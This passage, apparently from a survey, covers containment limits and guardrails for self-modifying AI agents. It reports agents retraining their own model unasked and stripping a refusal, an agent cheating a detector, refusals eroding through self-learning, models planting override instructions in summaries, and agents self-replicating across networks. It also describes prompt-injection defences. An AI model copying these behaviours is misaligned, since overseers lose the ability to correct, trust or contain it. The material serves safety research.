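2. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$. Build a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and afterwards performs an act that harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when $T$ stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful act.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops. Since no procedure can determine that in every case, the harm-checker cannot exist.

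Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They add that in practice people could, at best, make the error rate as small as they like but never zero.

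Newspapers took this as proof that AI safety is impossible, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge responded in February. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) depends on the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers can verify a particular program, especially one they wrote with verification in mind, and they have done so for an entire operating system. CSER adds that developers could build an AI so that it never runs arbitrary subroutines.

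Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that verification works for restricted classes of programs, but that a machine under such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that epidemics are not arbitrary problems either. CSER is right about the mathematics, but today's coding agents do not fit its description because they write and run new programs all day. Anyone relying on CSER's argument therefore has to restrict what such an agent may run.

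Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility result to self-modification. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a safety certificate. This applies to certificates that cover everything the agent might do. A spending cap enforced outside the agent guarantees much less, but it still holds however often the agent rewrites itself, because it doesn't depend on the agent's code.

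### What a gate gains by refusing

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Their proof relies heavily on the second requirement, that the machine be allowed to act when there is no reason to predict harm. A gate that may refuse undecided cases has to be right only about the programs it allows. It could, for example, spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless, allow the program if it finds one, and refuse it if the hour runs out. This gate always reaches a decision, and it never allows a harmful program as long as the premises of its proofs are true.

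A gate that blocks every harmful program must also refuse some harmless ones, because a gate that made no mistakes would be a perfect harm-checker, which cannot exist. There is also no best possible gate, because a designer can always improve one slightly by making an exception for a harmless program that it refuses. How much these refusals hinder an agent in practice depends on its work. An agent that mostly runs standard data-processing jobs may hardly be affected, while one that invents new algorithms may have most of its work held up.

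A runtime gate avoids the proof more easily, because it doesn't have to clear the program beforehand. It can let $T$ run and block the harmful act if the program reaches it, so it doesn't have to solve the halting problem. But it has to recognise the harmful act before it takes effect. If the harm builds up from many steps that each look innocent, stopping it requires predicting where they lead, which raises the same difficulty again.

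In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a filter of this sort. A judge function checks each of a model's outputs, and if one fails, the system instead returns a prepared output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns then satisfies the judge, whatever the model computes, as long as the model is certain to finish computing. The filter adds running time, and it reduces accuracy whenever the prepared output replaces a useful one.

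However, an agent is a model running in a loop, and a loop may never end. The judge also approves one output at a time, so it doesn't examine the behaviour of the whole loop. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They consider writing the judge function the main practical difficulty.

### The Gödel machine: a gate that demands proof

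A different approach is to check the self-modification itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

1. The initial software contains a problem solver, which does the ordinary work, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
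2. The searcher goes through candidate rewrites and possible proofs. It is looking for a theorem which states that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, relative to the axioms. However, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a proved rewrite may change everything except a hardware-reserved interface that holds the clock and the incoming data.

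Nobody has built a full version. The machine would need correct axioms about its environment, and for most real tasks nobody can write them down. It would also have to prove how a change to its code affects its success over the rest of its lifetime. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine in principle, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, and with limited time and memory, it also misses those whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber was not troubled by the limit in principle, arguing that people can't do much either where no proof exists.

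Later systems called Gödel machines no longer require a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls that requirement impractical and accepts a rewrite if experiments show better performance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, ask for a statistical certificate and limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. One way to do this is to divide a fixed allowance of error among the changes. If the total is 5%, the first change could use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The sum then never exceeds 5%, but each change needs stronger evidence than the last.

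Even the original design has a gap as a safeguard, because the theorem it requires is about utility. If switching off the activity log provably saved computing time, and the utility function did not include the log, the machine would switch it off. The machine is also allowed to rewrite the code that contains the gate, so the gate is not a hard guardrail.

A test moved outside the system can again become outdated. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that systems with a fixed outside criterion can exhaust their benchmark, exploit a judge's biases, or learn to score well without doing the task. Its design lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but a new evaluator takes over only after a check against correct answers that no evaluator controls, so one fixed standard remains.

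### A cap on what the agent can become

The theorem that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives a reason for fixed limits that has nothing to do with malice. They study an agent that learns from examples and keeps changing the set of rules it is able to learn. The capacity of such a set, its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that it can fit perfectly whatever the correct answers happen to be. If $G$ is the set of all rules that the agent could ever reach by modifying itself, then

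$$G \text{ is learnable} \iff \mathrm{VC}(G) \le K \text{ for some finite } K.$$

"Learnable" here means that for any chosen accuracy, some number of examples is enough, wherever they come from. The theorem is that an agent keeps this guarantee exactly when there is a ceiling on its capacity across all its possible self-changes.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the degree whenever that seems to help. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any 20 examples perfectly, even if coin tosses decided the answers. An agent with 20 examples that reaches degree 19 will therefore get a perfect score whether or not it can predict the next example. Each increase looks like progress because a higher degree never fits the examples worse. Wang and colleagues use the term "utility-learning tension" for this conflict between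 raising the agent's score and keeping it able to learn.

They propose two gates for every self-change. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity has a cap, and it must do better on separate validation examples by a margin:

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between a measured error rate and the true one. It counts twice because the old measurement may be too high and the new one too low. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, with high probability. If the agent starts with 30% errors, the best rule in the family has 10%, and $\tau$ is two percentage points, the gates will accept at most ten changes. The cap on capacity has to suit the amount of validation data, because four times the capacity requires roughly four times as many validation examples for the same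 $\varepsilon$.

A cap on capacity has to cover everything the agent could reach, much as a quota has to cover all of an agent's accounts together. Approving changes one at a time is not enough, because a set with a single rule has a capacity of zero, but an agent that moves through infinitely many such sets may reach every possible rule.

The assumptions are those of classical learning theory. The examples are independent draws from a source that never changes, the validation examples are separate from the training examples, nobody adjusts the cap after seeing the validation results, and the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time. A deployed agent violates several of these assumptions. Its actions affect what data it sees next, and it may change its tools and memory at the same time. Wang and colleagues accept that such cases need further mathematics and leave open how to compute a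 valid cap for a realistic agent.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. The theorem is also about error rates on a task, so an agent well under the cap could still do harm.

### Bostrom's case for treating control as a supplement

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies the limits discussed so far as capability control. Alfonseca and colleagues list his four types: boxing, which restricts the system's inputs and outputs; stunting, which gives it inferior hardware or data; tripwires, which shut it down if it becomes too dangerous; and incentives, which make it depend on rewards that people control. The first three can be hard limits. Incentives work only if the system wants the reward and, as Bostrom noted, trusts people to deliver it. His other category, motivation selection, aims to give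 the system goals that people would approve of.

Bostrom regarded capability control as at best temporary and auxiliary, for two main reasons. It becomes less reliable as the system gets better at finding what its designers overlooked, and the owners give up more by keeping the system contained. A completely isolated system is useless, so its owners have a strong reason to open a channel, and Bostrom argued that even a minimal channel cannot be entirely safe. Unless people intend to isolate the system forever, they will eventually have to rely on it having goals that give it no reason to look for gaps in the controls.

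The argument is persuasive when a system is far more intelligent than its keepers and in contact with them. It is weaker when the limit is something like a spending cap, which even a clever agent can get past only if the cap has a flaw or a person raises it.

Motivation selection can also fail. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system told to maximise happiness destroys life on Earth and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts. If an agent can rewrite its weights, its goals may change with them, so evidence that it had good goals last month becomes outdated, like any other test of the earlier model. Self-modifying agents therefore need both outside limits and motivation selection. Outside limits provide protection while people check whether the agent's goals have survived a change, and good goals make the agent less likely to push against those limits.

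### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think that outside limits could be enough on their own if they came with proofs. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they observe that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They propose defining precise guardrails on actions and requiring a proof of safety for each action an AI recommends. The AI itself may remain inscrutable. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

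Unlike the Gödel machine, the proposal puts the checker outside the AI and requires a proof of safety instead of benefit. It also has an advantage over most limits, because the checker does not need to improve when the AI does. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small program can check one mechanically, so the checker can judge proofs from a far more capable system. A stronger agent will find more proofs, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

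The impossibility results do not defeat this scheme, because it can refuse anything that lacks a proof. They do imply that it will also block some safe actions, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that these include actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect provably safe designs to become increasingly routine as automated theorem proving and methods for reading the internal workings of neural networks improve.

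Better theorem provers would not answer the objection that a proof is only as good as its premises. A proof about an action in the world needs a true description of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that physical, digital and social systems can all have precise formal models. This is reasonable for a computer chip, since engineers already work from such models. But nobody has a model of how an email will affect its reader that would support a proof, and a better prover would not supply one.

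The requirement can be wrong as well. A proof shows only that an action meets the rule as written, and Melo and colleagues found the same difficulty with their judge function. Defenders can reply that a useful requirement need not define harm in general. "No program except this one may open a network connection" is precise, and engineers can prove it of a particular operating system. But such a proof doesn't cover what people do with the messages the permitted program sends. CSER defends formal verification but concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a great potential source of risk.

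Whether proof is the "only path" depends on how much certainty people demand. Tegmark and Omohundro want a world that people can be extremely confident is safe, rather than one that merely turns out to be. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) remarked that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are rightly confident that none will start a nuclear war. They doubted that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. An agent that rewrites itself gives a particular reason for doubt, because this kind of confidence comes from long experience with programs that stay the same between updates.

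## Experiments on agents that are able to change themselves

Finding out whether an agent would replace the model it runs on requires giving it the means to do so and observing what it does, since product manuals cannot show this. The AI security company Irregular ran such an experiment and published the results in September 2026.

### A repair job that replaced the model

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that used two instances of the same open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download. One instance ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular invented. It initially scored 0% on test queries withheld from the agent.

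Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training tools, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples the agent had chosen), and deployed the result. From then on, both the application and future instances of the agent ran on the new model.

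Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when the task had a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even without any hint of training in the task or the code, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's executive summary is good evidence that the behaviour occurs but gives little evidence of how often, because it reports the direction of these effects without any rates.

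Two side effects remained after the repair. The updated model could memorize sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

Nobody had requested the retraining, but whoever set up the agent's access had permitted every step of it. An engineer reading the logs would have seen a training run and a deployment, both ordinary events. Only testing would have revealed the lost refusal. Requiring a person to approve each new model file would have held the update back, but the approver would still have needed those tests.

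Irregular chose to give one agent control of the weights, the training tools and the deployment route, and its experiment cannot show how many companies do the same. Retraining was also a sensible response to this particular fault, because kelp could not have been in any model's training data. An agent asked to fix a misaligned button would have no similar reason to change the weights.

Withholding training tools would not rule out self-modification. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and asked it to improve them. The researchers blocked training, so the model had to work out what was going wrong and write the new values with its own code. In eight sessions, the researchers' software checked the edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model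 withdrew five times. Two of the three edits it submitted brought statistically significant gains, and the better one raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The gain may have come more from removing a fault than from adding mathematical skill. The edited model ran out of room less often before answering, and on one problem the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

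Here people requested the change and could read the model's stated reason for each step, although the edit consisted of numbers. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. A rule against writing to the weights would have covered both experiments, while a rule against unapproved training runs would not have applied to any of this.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

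In most research on self-modification, the agent rewrites its scaffold but not its weights. The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which works in a loop and tests modified agents on coding problems, whereas Schmidhuber required a proof that each change would help.

1. An archive holds the working agents produced so far. At the start it contains only one, a simple coding agent with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files.
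2. The system selects a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have better odds, as do agents with few offspring, and every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. This copy is a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

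Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped later agents improve. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, scored lower than their predecessors. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Gains also tapered off quickly when only the original agent made the edits.

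After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved agent 30.7%. That best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system had used to compare agents, which gives an idea of how much selection can inflate a score. The SWE-bench figures may be somewhat inflated too, because they come from tasks that guided the selection.

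But the improvement went beyond fitting the test, since it carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not been evolved on, against 14.2% for the starting agent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the original SWE-bench run, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting scaffold solved 19.0%. The gains came from ordinary features, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best.

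The researchers asked for self-modification but did not choose the changes, and no person approved a change before the system tested it. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, monitored the code changes, and never used the resulting agents for real development. The agents could not change how selection worked or how the archive was maintained. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced an average of fewer than six new agents a day. One person could have read every change at that rate, so this experiment gives little support to the premise that human review is slower than self-modification.

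Claude sometimes wrote as though it had run a tool when it had not. In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to fix this and used an automatic detector to score each agent from 0 to 2. One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had defeated the detector without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's code and told the agents not to change the markers it relied on, but this instruction was a soft guardrail and failed to prevent the cheating. They noticed because they examined the agent's changes as well as its score. They report that such cheating was more common when agents could see the detector's code.

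The main results have a related weakness as evidence about deployed agents, because SWE-bench measures only how well an agent repairs code. If a self-edit had raised the score but also made the agent more likely to expose passwords, the benchmark would still have recorded an improvement.

### When the improver can change too

Ren and colleagues describe two later systems that give the agent more control over the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. If a reviewer checked Live-SWE-Agent only at the end of a round, the modified agent would already have acted.

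The Darwin Gödel Machine had one fixed, hand-written step that turned test results into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does the task and the part that rewrites the program, so each rewrite can change how later rewrites happen. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are medians of five runs on tasks the agents had not trained on.

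| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Some of the early gain in paper review came from learning the answer format, because the starting agent scored zero for using the wrong one. The lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant in either column. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

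In a more telling test, of transfer, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on those two tasks and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics. The best graders reached a median score of 0.630, while the starting hyperagent made no progress in the same number of attempts. Transferring only the part that does the rewriting gave nearly the same result, 0.620. The agents had therefore learned something about improving agents that was useful outside the tasks they had practised on.

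Some of what the agents had learned was in the code they wrote for themselves, including a tracker for comparing versions and a lasting memory of which changes had worked. The researchers had asked for general improvement, not specifically for a memory. Anyone designing a limit for the starting agent, which had no such memory, would have designed it for a program that soon no longer existed.

These results do not amount to runaway growth. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, and the difference is not significant. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating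 self-improvement.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could in the future evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret, and that safeguards like theirs may become strained or infeasible. In their own experiments, the sandbox had no general access to outside networks, the researchers logged every change and published the logs, and the hyperagents could not alter how the system scored or selected them. They give safety as one reason for this last restriction, but they name lifting it as a direction for future work and report preliminary results with an editable selection step.

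### Rewriting an assistant that people use

These systems all began with small research programs. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead applied self-rewriting to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels. MOSS collects conversations in which the assistant did badly, which it finds through scans of recent sessions or user complaints. An outside coding agent then diagnoses the fault, plans a change, and writes it into the assistant's source code, with a review after the plan and another after the code. MOSS replays the failed conversations on isolated copies of the new version and, if the results are good enough, asks the user for permission to install it.

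Cai and colleagues tested one cycle of MOSS on four business-audit tasks. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, but only one task's average cleared the pass mark of 0.75. These four tasks were also the failures MOSS was meant to fix, so the result shows that it could repair known faults, but not that it improved the assistant in general. The researchers also set the software to grant permission automatically instead of asking the user.

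MOSS's edit is more relevant to hard limits than the score is. It added 177 lines of code, including a check that runs before each tool call and refuses a certain pattern of command. Many developers would put a gate in this same part of an assistant. A system that can add a check there can presumably remove one, which is a strong reason to keep hard limits outside the code that MOSS rewrites.

MOSS uses a separate program on the host computer, outside the assistant, to swap versions and restore the last good one if the new one fails a set of health checks. But these checks test only whether the assistant is running and responding, so a version that had lost a safety check would pass them and stay in service.

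In normal use, the user would request or approve the change and could read the plan and the code beforehand. Consent was automatic in the test, so the results cannot show how carefully users would read 177 lines of code before agreeing.

### Refusals that wore away

Self-improvement can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In the paper's most striking experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. The agent then received requests for harmful code, first without the strategies in its prompt and then with them. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

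The weights were the same throughout, so the text in the prompt made the difference. The comparison alone does not show whether the agent's advice to itself caused the change or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect. The two figures also changed by different amounts. In about a quarter of cases, the agent no longer refused but did not produce working harmful code either.

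Shao and colleagues tested seven other models on 40 invented case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded an agent's earlier actions and the feedback on them. A service agent whose records linked refunds with happy customers, for instance, might start offering refunds that nobody had asked for. In one medical case, an agent responded to a patient with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of users or owners, in more than 60% of cases. Real histories might point less clearly towards the bad shortcut than these invented ones, but the team observed similar results when it simulated the interactions instead.

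Training had comparable effects. Every model that trained on data it had generated scored lower on safety afterwards. In two of them, measured every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety trended gradually downward. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Agents that built or downloaded their own tools created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time.

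In all these experiments, the researchers had permitted the agents to learn, but nobody had asked for weaker refusals. Anyone could have read the coding agent's strategies, but would have had no obvious reason to connect them with harmful requests. The researchers found the loss because they ran a safety test before and after the agent learned. On a deployed agent, it could go unnoticed until someone made a harmful request. The experiments don't establish how quickly a deployed agent's refusals would weaken, since its owner may prune its memory or replace the model every few months.

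Shao and colleagues found that safety declined as a by-product of learning, whereas OpenAI has reported something closer to deliberate instruction. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and then continue from the summary alone. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into these summaries. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling attempts to override the model's rules, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. The models had permission to write summaries, but they added the instructions spontaneously. OpenAI could find them because the summaries are plain text. The count of 27 is hard to interpret without the total number of summaries, and training rewards may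 encourage behaviour that is rarer in a finished product.

### Agents that copy themselves

An agent can also copy itself without changing its code or weights. In 2026, Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into other computers and start working copies there. Every copy received the instruction to find another machine and do the same. The Decoder reports that the success rate in this test environment rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

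Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate by installing a copy of Qwen, an open-weights model. The researchers used Qwen because, as Live in the Future explains, commercial models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights. GPT-5.4 succeeded at the same task in 33% of attempts. Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, also succeeded in 33% of attempts, but it was copying its own weights. Its result is therefore the relevant one for self-replication in the strict sense.

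In one run, an agent built on Qwen moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each country. The researchers stopped it after less than three hours, according to Edge Briefing AI's *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (2026). They were watching and knew what to look for, whereas the owner of any one of those machines would have seen only a single intrusion.

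The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto built a self-replicating agent that did its reasoning on the machines it had taken over. CyberMaterial reports that the agent, using a free model, compromised 27 of the 33 systems in a simulated company network in seven days. An agent that runs a free model on seized computers has no commercial provider that could cut off its access to the model.

Outside experts found the Palisade results less impressive than headlines suggested. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and compared it to automated hacking rather than "machine life". Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer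 to computer by itself.

They are right that self-spreading programs are old, and the comparison suggests that ordinary network security would stop many of these agents. Their speed is less reassuring. A successful hop in Palisade's tests took about fifty minutes, according to Live in the Future, so a chain could pass through nine machines in an eight-hour night even if each copy made only one more. This assumes that every hop succeeds and no defender interferes. Palisade had also told its agents to spread, so the success rates measure what an agent can do on request, not whether a deployed agent would copy itself unasked.

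## Experiments with rules checked before each action

Researchers have also tested the guardrails themselves by placing a check between an agent and its tools, then measuring how many forbidden actions get through and how much useful work the check prevents.

### One tool call, from proposal to record

Suppose a company's agent decides it needs more computing power and tries to order €62,000 worth through the purchasing system. A gate would handle the order in six steps.

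1. The model writes a request to use the purchasing tool. Nothing has happened yet, because a model only produces text and other software has to carry out the call.
2. The gate turns the request into a typed action, which is a record with fixed fields. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, use fields for the operation, its target, its parameters, its risk category and the circumstances. Here the operation is "create purchase order" and one parameter is the amount.
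3. The gate looks up the rules for that operation and any history they depend on, such as this week's spending.
4. The gate decides. AgentBound, the system that Kaul and colleagues describe, collects verdicts from three sets of rules: the permissions that the owner delegated, the owner's rules of conduct, and the rules of the site that will receive the order. The most restrictive verdict wins, so no set of rules can permit what another forbids.
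5. The gate passes a permitted order to the tool. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, requires it to repeat the checks first if a human reviewer has changed the order.
6. The gate records the decision. AgentBound's record identifies the exact version of every rule involved, and both the agent and the gate sign it, so an auditor can rerun the decision later.

A mistake in step 2 undermines every later step. As with Schneider's ban on sending, the gate has to detect every way of placing an order, including through a shell command or a script that the agent has just written.

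### Checks before, during and after an action

SARC is a design for agents in regulated businesses. It has four enforcement points:

- The pre-action gate checks what the request itself reveals. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers within 600 seconds.
- The action-time monitor watches a tool call in progress and can interrupt it, for instance when its costs pass a limit.
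- The post-action auditor compares the situation before and after. It cannot prevent an action that has already finished, but it can stop or slow the next one.
- The escalation router sends flagged actions to a person and returns the ruling.

One could instead train the agent with a penalty for breaking the rule. Besanson gives a short argument against relying on this. Suppose a risky action brings a gain $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise breaks the rule and incurs a penalty $M$. A safe action brings nothing. An agent that maximises its expected reward will take the risk whenever

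$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

With a gain of €1,000 and a penalty of €1 million, the agent accepts any risk of the penalty below about 0.1%. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. A gate that refuses the action blocks it regardless of how much the agent stands to gain.

Besanson tested SARC in a simulation where a buyer places 1,000 orders and earns more reward the more it spends. When the only check was an audit afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders above the limit went through per run. SARC and two simpler designs that also checked the amount beforehand let none through.

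The simulation also had a softer limit on total spending over any 24 hours. A comparison system that did not respond to overspending exceeded this limit 937 times per run. SARC slowed later orders after each breach and exceeded it 99 times. Besanson acknowledges that any system with the same slowdown should do about as well. A gate that kept a running total could have refused the orders that broke the limit in advance, as in the earlier example of a weekly cap on computing.

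The drawback was that about 160 orders per run went to a person. At the simulation's six minutes per case, that is 16 hours of human work for every 1,000 orders.

### Four kinds of rule

The best-known designs differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or prompt the model to reconsider its plan. The last response leaves the decision to the model, so it is a soft guardrail even though a hard check triggers it.

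*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits an agent to the tool calls its current task needs. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. At first the agent may only search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, so a language model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The system blocks this because no rule permits sending email.

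The language model that proposes these changes might fall for a planted instruction too. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval, so without it the agent's permissions can only shrink. This is very close to what advocates of hard limits want for self-modifying agents. However, the guarantee depends on the approver's judgment, and Progent lets users approve every expansion automatically.

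CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a planning model writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A separate, quarantined model reads emails and web pages but cannot change that program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the quarantined model has no tools, and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before each call. For example, a rule might let the agent send a file only to an address the user supplied, so an address planted in a web page would fail the check even if it looked ordinary.

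*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises using a restricted form of Python for these programs. Python settles many details only when a program runs, which makes the programs hard to analyse beforehand and weakens the guarantees about where data can flow.

VIGIL can refer to everything the agent has done so far. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed it for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. One of their rules requires an agent to validate an archive before deleting the original files. For every step $e$ that deletes a folder $x$, there must be an earlier step $e'$ that validated an archive of the same folder:

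$$\text{delete}(e,x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, e' \prec e:\ \text{validated}(e',x).$$

Suppose an agent archives two folders, "reports" and "drafts", validates only the archive of "drafts", and then asks to delete "reports". Each call is harmless by itself, and a validation did come before the deletion. VIGIL gives the rule and the record of the run to the solver, which finds that they contradict each other, and VIGIL blocks the deletion. VIGIL can also express a rule that one step must eventually follow another, but it can check such a rule only when the run ends, as one would expect from the theorem on enforceable rules.

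### Hard budgets and the length of a single call

In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this case to argue for budgets enforced by software outside the agent. Their contracts cap an agent's time, money, tool calls and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A monitor updates the agent's total usage after each step and halts the agent when it reaches a cap.

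An agent that starts helpers must give them budgets out of its own. If the parent has a budget $B$ and gives helper $i$ a budget $b_i$, the system requires $\sum_i b_i \le B$, so an agent cannot multiply its resources by starting more helpers.

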